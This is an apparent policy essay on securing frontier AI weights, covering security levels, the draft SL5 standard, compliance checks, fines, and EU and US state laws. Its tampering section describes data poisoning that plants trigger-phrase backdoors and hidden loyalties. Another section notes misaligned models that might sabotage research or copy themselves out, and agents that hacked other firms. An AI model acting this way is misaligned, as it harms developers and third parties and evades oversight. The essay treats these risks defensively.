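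AI chips are another gap. The experts who advised RAND overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important. With this technique, the chip keeps data in a protected area while working on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. Confidential computing was not ready for commercial use on AI chips in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later draft specification of the top level, found in March 2026 that important parts were still missing. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and commercial designs do not claim to withstand physical attack.

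Defences against customers who try to copy a model using its answers are also immature. RAND recommends detecting and blocking suspicious patterns across many accounts, but rates such measures as less reliable than its other recommendations.

A prescriptive rule cannot sensibly require companies to install a product that nobody sells. Where no product exists, a regulator could set a date by which developers must achieve the required result and ask for evidence of progress before then. This would also put pressure on chip makers. The draft SL5 standard warns that security features take years to develop and that customers who want them must ask while a chip is still being designed.

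### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft with help from security staff at frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

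*SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts everything sensitive on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Software can access the weights only in "Weight Enclaves" within this network. Staff must test code and sign it cryptographically before running it there, and the chips reject anything unsigned. Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical limit on its outbound connection should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

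The rooms need shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

The draft's format would suit a regulator. It adds notes and values to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use, so a company can see exactly what is new. However, the draft would need substantial changes to become law. It lets a company decide which of its models need SL5, and the company's own chief security officer or site manager can accredit the building. Where the draft gives no value for a control, the company picks one. These choices are reasonable for a voluntary document, but under a compulsory regime someone outside the company would have to decide which models need SL5 and accredit the building.

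The Task Force says it is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, and whether encryption can secure a long-distance link between two sites against the strongest states. Both questions affect what a law can reasonably demand. If only the government can vet people to the necessary standard, a statute that requires SL5 must also let companies use government vetting.

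SL5 would also be hard to apply to models sold to the public. The draft's main example is a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Such a laboratory could keep the model on an isolated network, but a company with millions of online customers could not. For public services, RAND proposes the tamper-proof device that runs a model without ever releasing its weights, but in 2024 it knew of no working example. Until one exists, requiring SL5 for every Tier 1 model would probably take those models off the public market. A narrower rule could require SL5 only for models that a developer keeps for internal use, and require other Tier 1 developers to prepare for it.

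### Tampering with a model

Most of the controls described so far stop weights from being stolen. A limit on outbound data doesn't stop an attacker who wants to corrupt a model, because that attacker sends something in.

An attacker could alter finished weights, but poisoning the training data may be easier. A few planted documents might train the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure code. This kind of hidden response is called a backdoor. A model with a hidden loyalty secretly serves the interests of a person or government. The person who instills it might be a senior employee authorized to direct the model's training.

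Some SL3 measures help detect tampering. RAND recommends keeping a protected master copy of security software and frequently comparing the working versions with it, and notes that developers could extend this method to check the integrity of the whole system. For weights, a developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint at the end of training and check it before each use, which would expose later tampering. But if an attacker had already poisoned the training data, the fingerprint would still match, because the developer would have recorded it from the corrupted model.

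*SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes further and treats outside data as a possible source of contamination. All outside data must stay in an area physically separate from internal systems until automated tools have screened it. People then review what the tools flag, or at least a sample of it. According to the draft, even the best available tools do not work well enough against sophisticated attackers, and more research is needed. For now, a regulator can therefore require the separate area and the review, but cannot require the screening to succeed.

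SAFE-AI's sample outcome forbids tampering with model weights but does not mention training data or code. A developer could protect its finished weights from tampering and still release a model that an enemy had manipulated through its training data or code. A better rule would cover everything that determines the weights, require two people to approve any change to it, and require a record of what went into each training run. With that record, investigators could at least trace a backdoor after someone discovered it.

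### Research secrets

A competitor or foreign state may not need the weights if it learns how the developer produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's method to protect algorithmic insights, which are techniques or pieces of design knowledge that materially improve an AI system. It identifies 44 ways to steal an insight and proposes five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker.

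Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are small and people can remember them. The 1-terabyte model would take years to leak through a restricted connection, but a new training method might fit into a few lines of code, which would pass through the same connection in a moment. An employee could also explain the method in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. Someone who improves the training data would not learn how the reinforcement learning works, and a spy in one team could reveal only that team's part. The two lowest levels mostly extend normal business security. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate network areas and measures against disloyal staff. The top two could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel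 and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare or depend on government support.

These measures would be hard to make compulsory. AI researchers make progress partly by talking to one another, so separating them could slow the work that the rules are meant to protect. Limits on travel and communication would also intrude on employees' private lives. The framework deliberately lets each organisation decide which insights deserve protection, but a law would need a criterion. Training compute would not be a suitable one, because a valuable idea may come from an experiment that uses little compute.

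A modest rule is easier to defend. It could require Tier 1 developers to identify their most sensitive insights, record who has access to each, and protect them at the third level. Higher levels would remain voluntary until a developer or the government could point to an insight whose loss would be as dangerous as losing the weights.

### Agents that reach outside systems

AI systems can also be the source of an attack. An agent is a model that carries out tasks through software, for example by running programs and sending requests to other computers. AI agents from several companies had hacked into other firms before the White House accord of September 2026. An agent can cause this kind of damage even if its weights never leave their authorized location.

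Data limits designed to stop theft are almost useless for stopping an agent from breaking into other computers. The SL4 limit for a 1-terabyte model allows 50 GB of outbound data a year, enough for 50 million one-kilobyte commands. An agent might need only a few hundred to break into a poorly protected server. The risk depends on which computers the agent can reach and which passwords it holds.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, since they might sabotage research or copy themselves out. It argues that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models, but version 0.1 contains no measures designed specifically for the models. The draft lets models write and run research experiments without full human review of the code if they do so in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves.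 The air gap would still keep those agents off the internet, but there might be no equivalent barrier at SL3 or SL4, where the developer's wider network remains connected.

The case for compulsory isolation is strongest for tests of hacking ability. In these tests the developer tells an agent to break into something, so a configuration mistake could lead a capable agent to attack a real company. That company would bear the harm despite having no say in the test. The same gap between private and public losses justifies rules on weights, but isolation is cheaper because a developer can build practice targets on a closed network.

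Isolation reduces what a test can reveal. An agent may behave differently on a small imitation of the internet, and some tasks make sense only with live websites. A rule could allow exceptions for tests that need outside access, provided the agent can contact only a short list of approved addresses and a person can stop it immediately. These exceptions should not cover tests that invite an agent to attack.

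The developer also has to check that the isolation works. RAND's SL4 measures include placing software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself and contact an outside computer. If it succeeds, the security team learns that the isolation has failed. Running the same check before every risky test would be a simple prescriptive requirement. The check would also detect if an employee had connected a closed network to the internet by mistake.

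## Checking compliance and punishing failure

A security rule changes what developers do only if someone can check whether they follow it and make them comply if they don't. Brundage et al. (2026), writing on how to audit frontier AI companies, observe that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

SAFE-AI would give its new institute several ways to check whether developers comply. The plan is hypothetical, so no developer has gone through these checks, but an invented company called Elm can illustrate what each might find. Elm earns $20 billion a year and has a 1-terabyte model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so it belongs in Tier 1. Last year its engineers moved the model to a new data centre and left a copy of the weights on an old server in the office network. Nobody recorded the copy, and only one engineer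 remembers it.

### One developer and its forgotten server

After registering its model, Elm would submit its security plan to the institute for review. A good reviewer could spot a gap in the planned defences, such as a limit on outbound data that covers only some connections. But the plan would describe only what Elm intends to do, so it would leave out any server Elm had forgotten.

The review also involves a conflict of interest, because under SAFE-AI the same team would help develop security plans, review them and inspect the results. Inspectors who found a flaw might have to criticise their own advice. Developers will need advice, especially at first, but it should come from staff who don't review the plans or inspect the results.

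Inspectors would visit Elm's sites, interview security staff, developers and executives, and compare the plan with what people actually do, which could expose controls that exist only on paper. Inspectors who visited only the rooms listed in the plan would still miss the old server. They would be more likely to find it if they asked engineers about the move to the new data centre, or compared Elm's purchases of storage equipment with the equipment in the plan. An inspection also covers only the day of the visit, and a company that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, so a bill should allow unannounced visits. It should also set a minimum audit frequency for Tier 1, because SAFE-AI specifies yearly audits for Tier 2 but only "regular" ones for Tier 1.

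The government penetration test is the check most likely to find the server. Teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already test defence contractors free of charge, would attack Elm's systems. If they started with an ordinary employee's login, they would probably search the office network for neglected machines like this one, as a real intruder would.

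A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. The testers have limited time, and they are unlikely to bribe or blackmail Elm's staff. If a team has an even chance of finding a particular flaw, two independent teams will both miss it a quarter of the time. The institute would use the test results to recommend improvements, but the plan does not require Elm to make them. A serious finding should automatically lead to a corrective action plan.

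Elm would also have to run regular vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known software flaws, and send the institute the results. Only an internal scan, which runs from behind the firewall, would be likely to reach the old server, because an external scan examines the network from outside. The internal scan might report out-of-date software without revealing that the machine held the weights, and it would not detect a flaw nobody had yet discovered.

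Elm would have to report a significant security incident, such as unauthorised access or data theft, within 72 hours of discovering it. Early reports would let the institute warn other developers about the same attacker. But the deadline runs from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring has little to report. If a thief copied the weights from the old server and Elm didn't notice, the 72-hour period would not start.

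The word "significant" could cause years of argument. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology review of OpenAI's federal proposal, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. A list of specific events would be easier to apply. It could include any unexplained copy of the weights and any transfer above the limit on outbound data. It should also include any case of an AI agent entering an outside system without permission, since SAFE-AI's examples appear to concern only attacks on the developer.

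Quarterly risk reports would cover smaller events, such as attempted intrusions, and figures such as how quickly Elm's security team detects and responds to attacks. These could show, for example, that responses were getting slower. However, the average detection time leaves out every attack that Elm never detected. A developer that installs better monitoring will report more incidents and may look worse than a careless competitor. The nuclear regulator uses reports like these to decide where to send inspectors, which is a better use than deciding whom to fine.

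Finally, employees could report suspected violations to the institute in confidence, and Elm would not be allowed to retaliate. The engineer who remembers the server might report it. Whistleblowers can also expose deliberate deception that a scan would miss, such as a falsified report. But they might not stay anonymous. If only 20 people may copy the weights, as RAND suggests for SL3, a detailed complaint about copying could easily reveal who wrote it.

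### How checks have failed in other industries

Health care and defence both provide evidence against relying on self-assessment. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, enforces the rules on health data. At first it relied mainly on organisations' own assessments, then it audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) that many had made negligible efforts to comply or could not show a serious attempt.

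The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) describes security problems at nine defence contractors. Contractors lacked multifactor authentication, had weak passwords, left known flaws unrepaired or kept poor records of security incidents. Nine companies are too few to show how common these problems were across the industry.

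A later case shows how inaccurate a company's own score can be. The contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 on a scale with a maximum of 110. An outside audit found that it had not implemented 78 per cent of the required measures and put its score at −142, since missing measures subtract points. MORSECORP kept reporting 104 after receiving that result, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The company's head of security sued on the government's behalf. MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000, according to the Department of Justice. The settlement does not indicate that anyone stole data.

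A developer's own certificate should therefore never be the only evidence for a Tier 1 or Tier 2 model. SAFE-AI follows this rule by requiring audits in both tiers. It does less for whistleblowers than the law used against MORSECORP, which gives them a share of the money recovered. An AI researcher who holds company shares could lose far more than a salary by reporting a violation, so protection from dismissal may not be enough. The law used against MORSECORP concerns false claims for government money and would generally not cover a developer that takes none, but a bill could instead pay whistleblowers a share of any fine.

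Auditing alone did not solve the problem in health care. The audits of 2016 and 2017 covered at most eight of the 180 requirements in the regulator's checklist. Only two of those eight concerned security, and none covered physical or technical safeguards. Auditors reviewed documents at their desks, and the regulator never made the fuller site visits it had planned. It had started no new audits by mid-2024, citing a lack of money.

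The regulator also did little about the faults it found. More than 70 of the audited organisations had serious compliance problems, but the regulator opened only three follow-up reviews and did not require any repairs. Participation in the audits was voluntary, and the regulator feared that compulsory repairs would discourage organisations from taking part.

The regulator also argued that an organisation could choose to pay a fine instead of agreeing to a repair plan. The HHS Office of Inspector General disagreed, because paying a fine does not release anyone from the duty to comply. The regulator has asked Congress for power to seek court orders to force organisations to comply. In July 2026 the inspector general closed its recommendation on timely repairs as unimplemented and the other three as implemented.

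An AI law could avoid this dispute with a few explicit provisions. Audits should be compulsory and should test technical controls. Every serious finding should have a repair deadline and a second inspection. The law should also state that a developer that pays a fine must still make the repair, and it should let the institute ask a court to order that repair.

Mitch and colleagues cite tests by Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), who found that some of the scanners used to certify companies' payment card security did not consistently detect known flaws. Companies sometimes received certificates despite serious weaknesses in their systems. Mitch and colleagues would require vulnerability scans under SAFE-AI but do not propose testing the scanners. The institute could build a dummy network with hidden flaws and approve only the scanners that find them. It could test human auditors the same way, by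 planting a few decoy weight files that a competent team should find.

The cloud programme's delays drove some federal agencies to unapproved services, which shows why a review needs a deadline. SAFE-AI sets no deadline for approving a security plan, so if the institute took a year, Elm would have to stop work or carry on without an approved plan. Under OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing before release, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government missed its deadline. Khan objects that such a rule would be weakest when the regulator was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

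A fair arrangement for security plans would let Elm continue work while it waits for a decision, provided it meets the basic prescriptive controls from the first day. The institute could have 90 days to decide, with one 30-day extension. If the institute missed both deadlines, an outside panel could decide within a few weeks, which would spare Elm an indefinite wait without approving its plan automatically.

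Some chemical plants found their programme's cybersecurity standards too outdated to be relevant, and the programme's legal authority then lapsed. An expiry date can force legislators to reconsider a law, but it can also end a useful one through neglect. A better design would give the technical standards a review date, perhaps every two years, and keep the old standards in force until new ones replace them. The institute's authority to inspect should continue until Congress votes to end it.

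### Who would do the checking

The health-data regulator had 130 investigators in 2010, 60 in 2022 and 91 in 2023. Yearly complaints rose from about 11,400 in 2010 to nearly 51,800 in 2022, so the number per investigator rose from about 88 to about 860. These figures include both civil rights and health-data complaints, and some cases take far less work than others, but no office could investigate carefully at that rate.

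An AI regulator would oversee far fewer organisations than the million or more that the health rules cover. If it had 60 inspectors for five frontier developers, it could assign 12 to each.

Tier 2 could quickly use up that advantage. Suppose 100 American developers fall into it, and each yearly audit takes four people one month. The audits would occupy about 33 full-time staff in a 60-person inspectorate, leaving the institute about 27 for the models that matter most. Narrowing Tier 2, or auditing its smaller models less often, would do more for security than spreading inspectors evenly.

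Realistic tests that simulate state attackers would need many more people. Simulating the kind of attacker that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop, at five developers at once, would take 500 specialists, more than five times the number of investigators the health-data regulator had in 2023. Government teams would therefore have to start with inside access and test one part of a system at a time.

According to Khan, a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the main difficulty to be the cost of experts, whom AI companies can pay much more, and of secure facilities for classified work. Special hiring powers, like those Congress gave the government's semiconductor programme, would let CAISI recruit faster but not close the pay gap.

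Many of the people qualified to inspect a frontier developer have worked for one, and some will want to return. An inspector who hopes for a job at Elm has a reason to be lenient. Khan recommends rules that keep staff away from cases involving a former employer and make them wait before they take a job with a company they regulated. A long wait could discourage good candidates, so it should apply only to companies the inspector personally inspected.

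Private auditors are the main alternative. Their numbers could grow with the number of developers, but few are qualified to audit frontier AI yet, and a company that hires and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having them selected independently. Under a stricter version, developers would pay a fee to the institute, which would choose the auditor and receive the report first.

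Government inspectors make more sense for Tier 1. They can use classified information about attackers, and with so few companies, the usual reason for relying on private firms doesn't apply. Private auditors could handle Tier 2 under the institute's supervision. The institute should start with Tier 1 and add other duties gradually. Khan warns that new agencies often disappoint when they must build several unfamiliar functions at once.

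### Repair before punishment

Suppose the penetration testers find Elm's old server. The institute would normally begin with a corrective action plan, which might allow 90 days for a moderate problem and 30 for a critical one. Elm would meet online each month with compliance officers to discuss progress, and the officers could adjust the deadlines. If Elm finished on time, it would return to good standing without further penalty.

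Thirty days is far too long to leave the server connected. A thief could copy the 250-gigabyte compressed version of the model in about 33 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Monthly meetings are also too rare for a 30-day plan, because the first one might fall on the deadline. The institute should be able to order immediate containment, which here means disconnecting the server within hours. Elm could then have 30 days to find out how the copy got there, search for other copies and change its procedures.

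Some repairs, such as redesigning a data centre, take much longer than 90 days. For these, the plan should require temporary protection and dated steps towards the permanent repair. Otherwise the regulator and the developer will keep extending the deadline, and it will have no force.

Letting companies fix violations without a fine encourages them to cooperate, but it also rewards those that wait for an inspector. The firm in the earlier worked example gained $80 million a year by leaving out a costly control. If inspectors took two years to notice and the firm then installed the control on time, it would keep $160 million and pay no fine. Under SAFE-AI, developers are fined when they fail to complete their repairs, so the fines punish the failure to fix a violation more than the violation itself.

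A developer should get a chance to fix a fault without a fine only if it reported the fault itself or could not reasonably have known about it. If it knowingly left out a control, the fine should at least equal what it saved by doing so. The prospect of a smaller fine can also encourage good security. Under American health law, the regulator must consider whether an organisation has had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months, and may reduce a fine if it has.

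### Fines and the cap on them

SAFE-AI has three illustrative bands of fines:

| Violation | Examples | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents; late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 for each |
| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure; wilful negligence; compromised sensitive systems | From $10 million, plus a daily fine, for instance $5 million, until the developer fixes the problem |

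The lower two bands are too small to influence a frontier developer's largest decisions. A firm that saved $80 million a year by not complying would still come out ahead after paying a $10 million fine, even if inspectors were certain to catch it. If it had a one in four chance of being fined each year, the fine would have to exceed $320 million ($80 million ÷ 0.25) for compliance to save it money.

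The penalty bands could also encourage developers to hide break-ins. A developer that reports a break-in late faces at most $500,000 for the delay, while compromised systems can bring a fine of at least $10 million. A company that expected the larger fine might stay silent and risk the smaller one. The repair process doesn't suit late reporting either, because a missed deadline can't be fixed. A bill should treat deliberate concealment as a critical violation, with an immediate fine. A developer that reports promptly should not be fined merely because a skilled attacker got in.

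In a footnote, Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a fixed share of yearly revenue, such as 2 per cent, to avoid a disproportionate burden. For Elm, that is $400 million. If it ignores a critical violation, it owes $10 million at the start and $5 million for each further day, so it reaches the cap after

($400 million − $10 million) ÷ $5 million = 78 days.

From the 79th day, continued violation adds nothing to the fine. The same calculation gives very different results for other companies:

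| Yearly revenue | Cap at 2% | Days until the fine reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | None; the cap is below the starting fine |
| $500 million | $10 million | None; the cap equals the starting fine |
| $2 billion | $40 million | 6 |
| $20 billion | $400 million | 78 |
| $400 billion | $8 billion | 1,598 |

The daily rate is too low to put much pressure on the largest company, which would owe about $1.8 billion after a full year, less than half of 1 per cent of its revenue. A daily fine set as a share of revenue would put similar pressure on companies of different sizes.

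The cap weakens the penalty most for a company with little revenue and a powerful model. A company with $100 million in revenue would pay no more than $2 million, however serious the violation. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The maximum fine would be about 1.4 per cent of that cost. For a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing, the maximum fine would be zero.

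The cap on fines could be based on a firm's revenue or its yearly spending on AI development, whichever is greater. This would keep the cap low for small firms with small projects, but not for a well-funded laboratory that has yet to earn anything. European data-protection law deals with low revenue by setting the maximum fine at a fixed amount or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher.

The footnote also leaves open whether the cap applies to each violation, each year or a company's whole history. If it applied to a whole history, Elm could reach it once and never face another fine. Nor is it clear whether a subsidiary's revenue includes its parent's, or which year's revenue counts. For a company whose revenue has tripled in a year, using the older figure would cut the cap by two-thirds. A yearly cap based on the whole corporate group's latest accounts would close most of these gaps.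 Daily fines for a continuing critical violation could exceed the cap if a court agreed.

### Publicity

The institute could also name developers that break the rules in the plan's "Annual Blacklist Summary". Customers might then leave or investors ask questions. Mitch and colleagues expect publicity to work best in industries that depend on public trust, such as health care and finance. Elm's business customers might care a great deal about a weakness that exposed their own data, but they have less reason to care about stolen weights, because the harm would fall mainly on other people.

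A yearly list could appear long after a customer needed the information, but a detailed notice published before Elm had fixed the problem would help attackers. The institute could tell affected customers and security agencies at once and publish the full account after the fix. It would also need to take care with its annual report on the industry, which is supposed to leave out company names, because there are only a handful of Tier 1 developers and readers might work out which company a figure describes.

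### When suspension is credible

For repeated or severe violations, the institute could halt the training or deployment of a developer's frontier models until the developer fixes the critical problems. Apart from bad publicity, this is the only penalty in the plan that would still put pressure on Elm after its fine reached the cap. But the threat works only if Elm believes the institute would carry it out.

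Elm has reason to doubt that the government would switch off a model that hospitals, banks and federal agencies use every day. Doing so would immediately hurt people who had no part in the violation. It also might not protect the weights, because they would remain on the same poorly secured machines after the public service closed.

The institute could more easily stop a new training run, because no customer relies on an unfinished model and Elm could later resume from the last saved copy of the weights. If Elm rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, almost as much as the daily fine, and the cap would not apply. Elm could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers. Losing time to competitors would probably put more pressure on Elm.

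The order should match the danger. If the problem is a forgotten server, disconnecting it is enough. If the training cluster itself is insecure, the institute should stop the run and have Elm move the unfinished weights somewhere safe. Shutting down a public model makes sense mainly when attackers are already inside the system that runs it, or when they could steal the weights through the service itself. Even then, allowing a short period to move essential users to another model would make the threat of a shutdown more believable.

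A statute would have to grant this power explicitly. The nuclear regulator can suspend a plant because the operator needs a licence, and the cloud programme can withdraw its approval. SAFE-AI requires developers to register but does not give them a licence that the institute could revoke. The institute would also need access to chip-use records to confirm that training had stopped.

SAFE-AI has no stated route of appeal, although RAND's industry-led option includes a committee for disputes. Elm could probably challenge a suspension in federal court under general administrative law, but a case might take months, and a suspension that long could ruin a small developer that had done nothing wrong. If the court lifted the suspension while it considered the case, the weights could stay exposed until it ruled.

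The health-data rules offer a usable model for fines. They give an organisation 30 days to submit evidence in its defence before the regulator proposes a penalty, and the case can then go to an administrative judge and on to appeal. An emergency suspension can't wait that long, so it could take effect immediately but end after 14 days unless an independent judge extended it. The institute would have to show a specific danger to the weights, and Elm could propose a narrower measure that removed that danger. Some of the evidence might come from intelligence agencies, so the judge and at least one of Elm's lawyers would need security clearance. SAFE-AI's own board should not hear the appeal, because it oversees major enforcement decisions.

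The grounds for suspension also need to be public. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, and a vague power to suspend would let any administration do this lawfully. A statute could limit suspension to listed security failures and require the institute to publish its written reasons, leaving out only classified details. Elm could then see what it had to fix, and a judge could tell whether the institute was protecting the weights or using the threat of suspension to win an unrelated concession.

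## What laws in force and pending bills already require

American law does not include SAFE-AI's inspections and fines, but a company like Elm already has security duties in the European Union and disclosure duties in California. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and members of Congress are working on several bills. The main difference among these laws is whether they require a developer to reach a certain level of protection or only to publish a plan and follow it. A developer could comply with the second kind by writing a weak plan and following it.

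### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the European market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Elm's model was trained with 20 times that much. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer with poor security would be in breach even if its paperwork were excellent, but the Act does not define "adequate".

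Most of the detail on the EU AI Act's security requirements for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is in a voluntary document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that those that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

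A signatory must first write a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. It must also cover "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the model can do now and may do later. The code does not name foreign intelligence services, so a developer has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack. The developer of a leading model would find it hard to deny expecting such attacks, and the Commission could challenge a goal that left states out. SAFE-AI's sample rule avoids this dispute by explicitly naming sophisticated state attackers.

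An appendix to the code lists specific measures. A developer should keep a register of every device and location where it stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and watch for copying to unmanaged devices. It should also screen staff who could reach the weights and guard against a model copying itself to outside systems. A developer can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, so the code, like SAFE-AI, mixes prescriptive and outcome-based rules. Elm's engineers might still have failed to record the copy on the old server, but an inspector could have cited the missing entry as a definite fault.

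Signatories also recognise that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This lets the standard rise as defences improve, without an amendment to the law. But competent engineers could disagree about what counts as state of the art, and a developer facing a fine would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

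The code's security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief could download the better one instead. The duty also ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. SAFE-AI's compute tiers include no such exemption, so a developer could have to guard an obsolete model against intelligence services for years.

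A developer might claim the exemption for a closed model that scores lower on average than the best open model but is better at virology. The Commission should compare the models on each dangerous capability separately, and exempt the closed model only if it is worse on all of them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls. It could ask Elm for its security goal, its register of weights and the results of its penetration tests. Examining the model would not reveal a forgotten server, and the Act has no equivalent of SAFE-AI's yearly audits or government break-in tests, so the Commission depends heavily on Elm's own documents. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

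The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Elm, with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $400 million under the cap that Mitch and colleagues suggest for SAFE-AI. A laboratory with no revenue could still pay €15 million. Signing the code does not protect a developer from a fine, but the Commission must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

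### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. Elm easily qualifies. Because the second test counts revenue and not investment, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold little would not have these duties.

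A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other topics, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This clause only requires the developer to describe its practices and sets no minimum standard for them.

Suppose Elm promises in its framework to keep an inventory of every copy of its weights. The old server would then put Elm in breach of the framework, and California could fine it. If Elm promises only "appropriate access controls", it could argue that it has kept that promise. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the security section vague.

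Developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. This is sensible, since a full description of a developer's defences would help attackers. But customers and journalists, who are supposed to judge the published framework, may never see the parts that matter most for security.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature describes the law's purpose as more transparency and acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may need further legislation.

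SB 53 is weakest on reporting theft. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but unauthorised access to model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft under this provision until someone was hurt, which could be too late to warn other developers. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

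Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 per cent of Elm's yearly revenue. The firm in the earlier example saved $80 million a year by leaving out a control, so it would treat the fine as a minor expense, though it might worry more about the damage to its reputation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and much stronger California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. The protections would have had to suit the risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled and patient attackers who often work for states. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits and incident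 reports within 72 hours.

Penalties under SB 1047 could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a training run that cost $140 million, the maximum fines would have been $14 million and $42 million. These would still have been smaller than the $80 million saving, but they would have grown with the size of the model. SB 1047 would also have required developers to protect weights during training, which SB 53 leaves to the developer's own framework.

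### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. As ARI described it in 2025, the bill the legislature passed required developers to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act largely follows California's approach of requiring large developers to publish a framework.

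The amended act still goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill legislators originally passed. An office with its own staff can compare developers' frameworks and ask why one company encrypts its stored weights and another doesn't. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly the office will enforce it.

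The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *United States*, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028.

An audit could catch a company that breaks the promises in its framework. If Elm had promised an inventory of its weights, a competent auditor might have found the old server by comparing the inventory with the company's storage purchases. But a compliance audit checks a company against its own plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass every year. The prospect of an audit may even encourage developers to promise less. Combining audits with a minimum standard would remove much of this incentive, because a developer could not lower its obligations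 below that minimum by rewriting its plan.

### The FRONTIER Act

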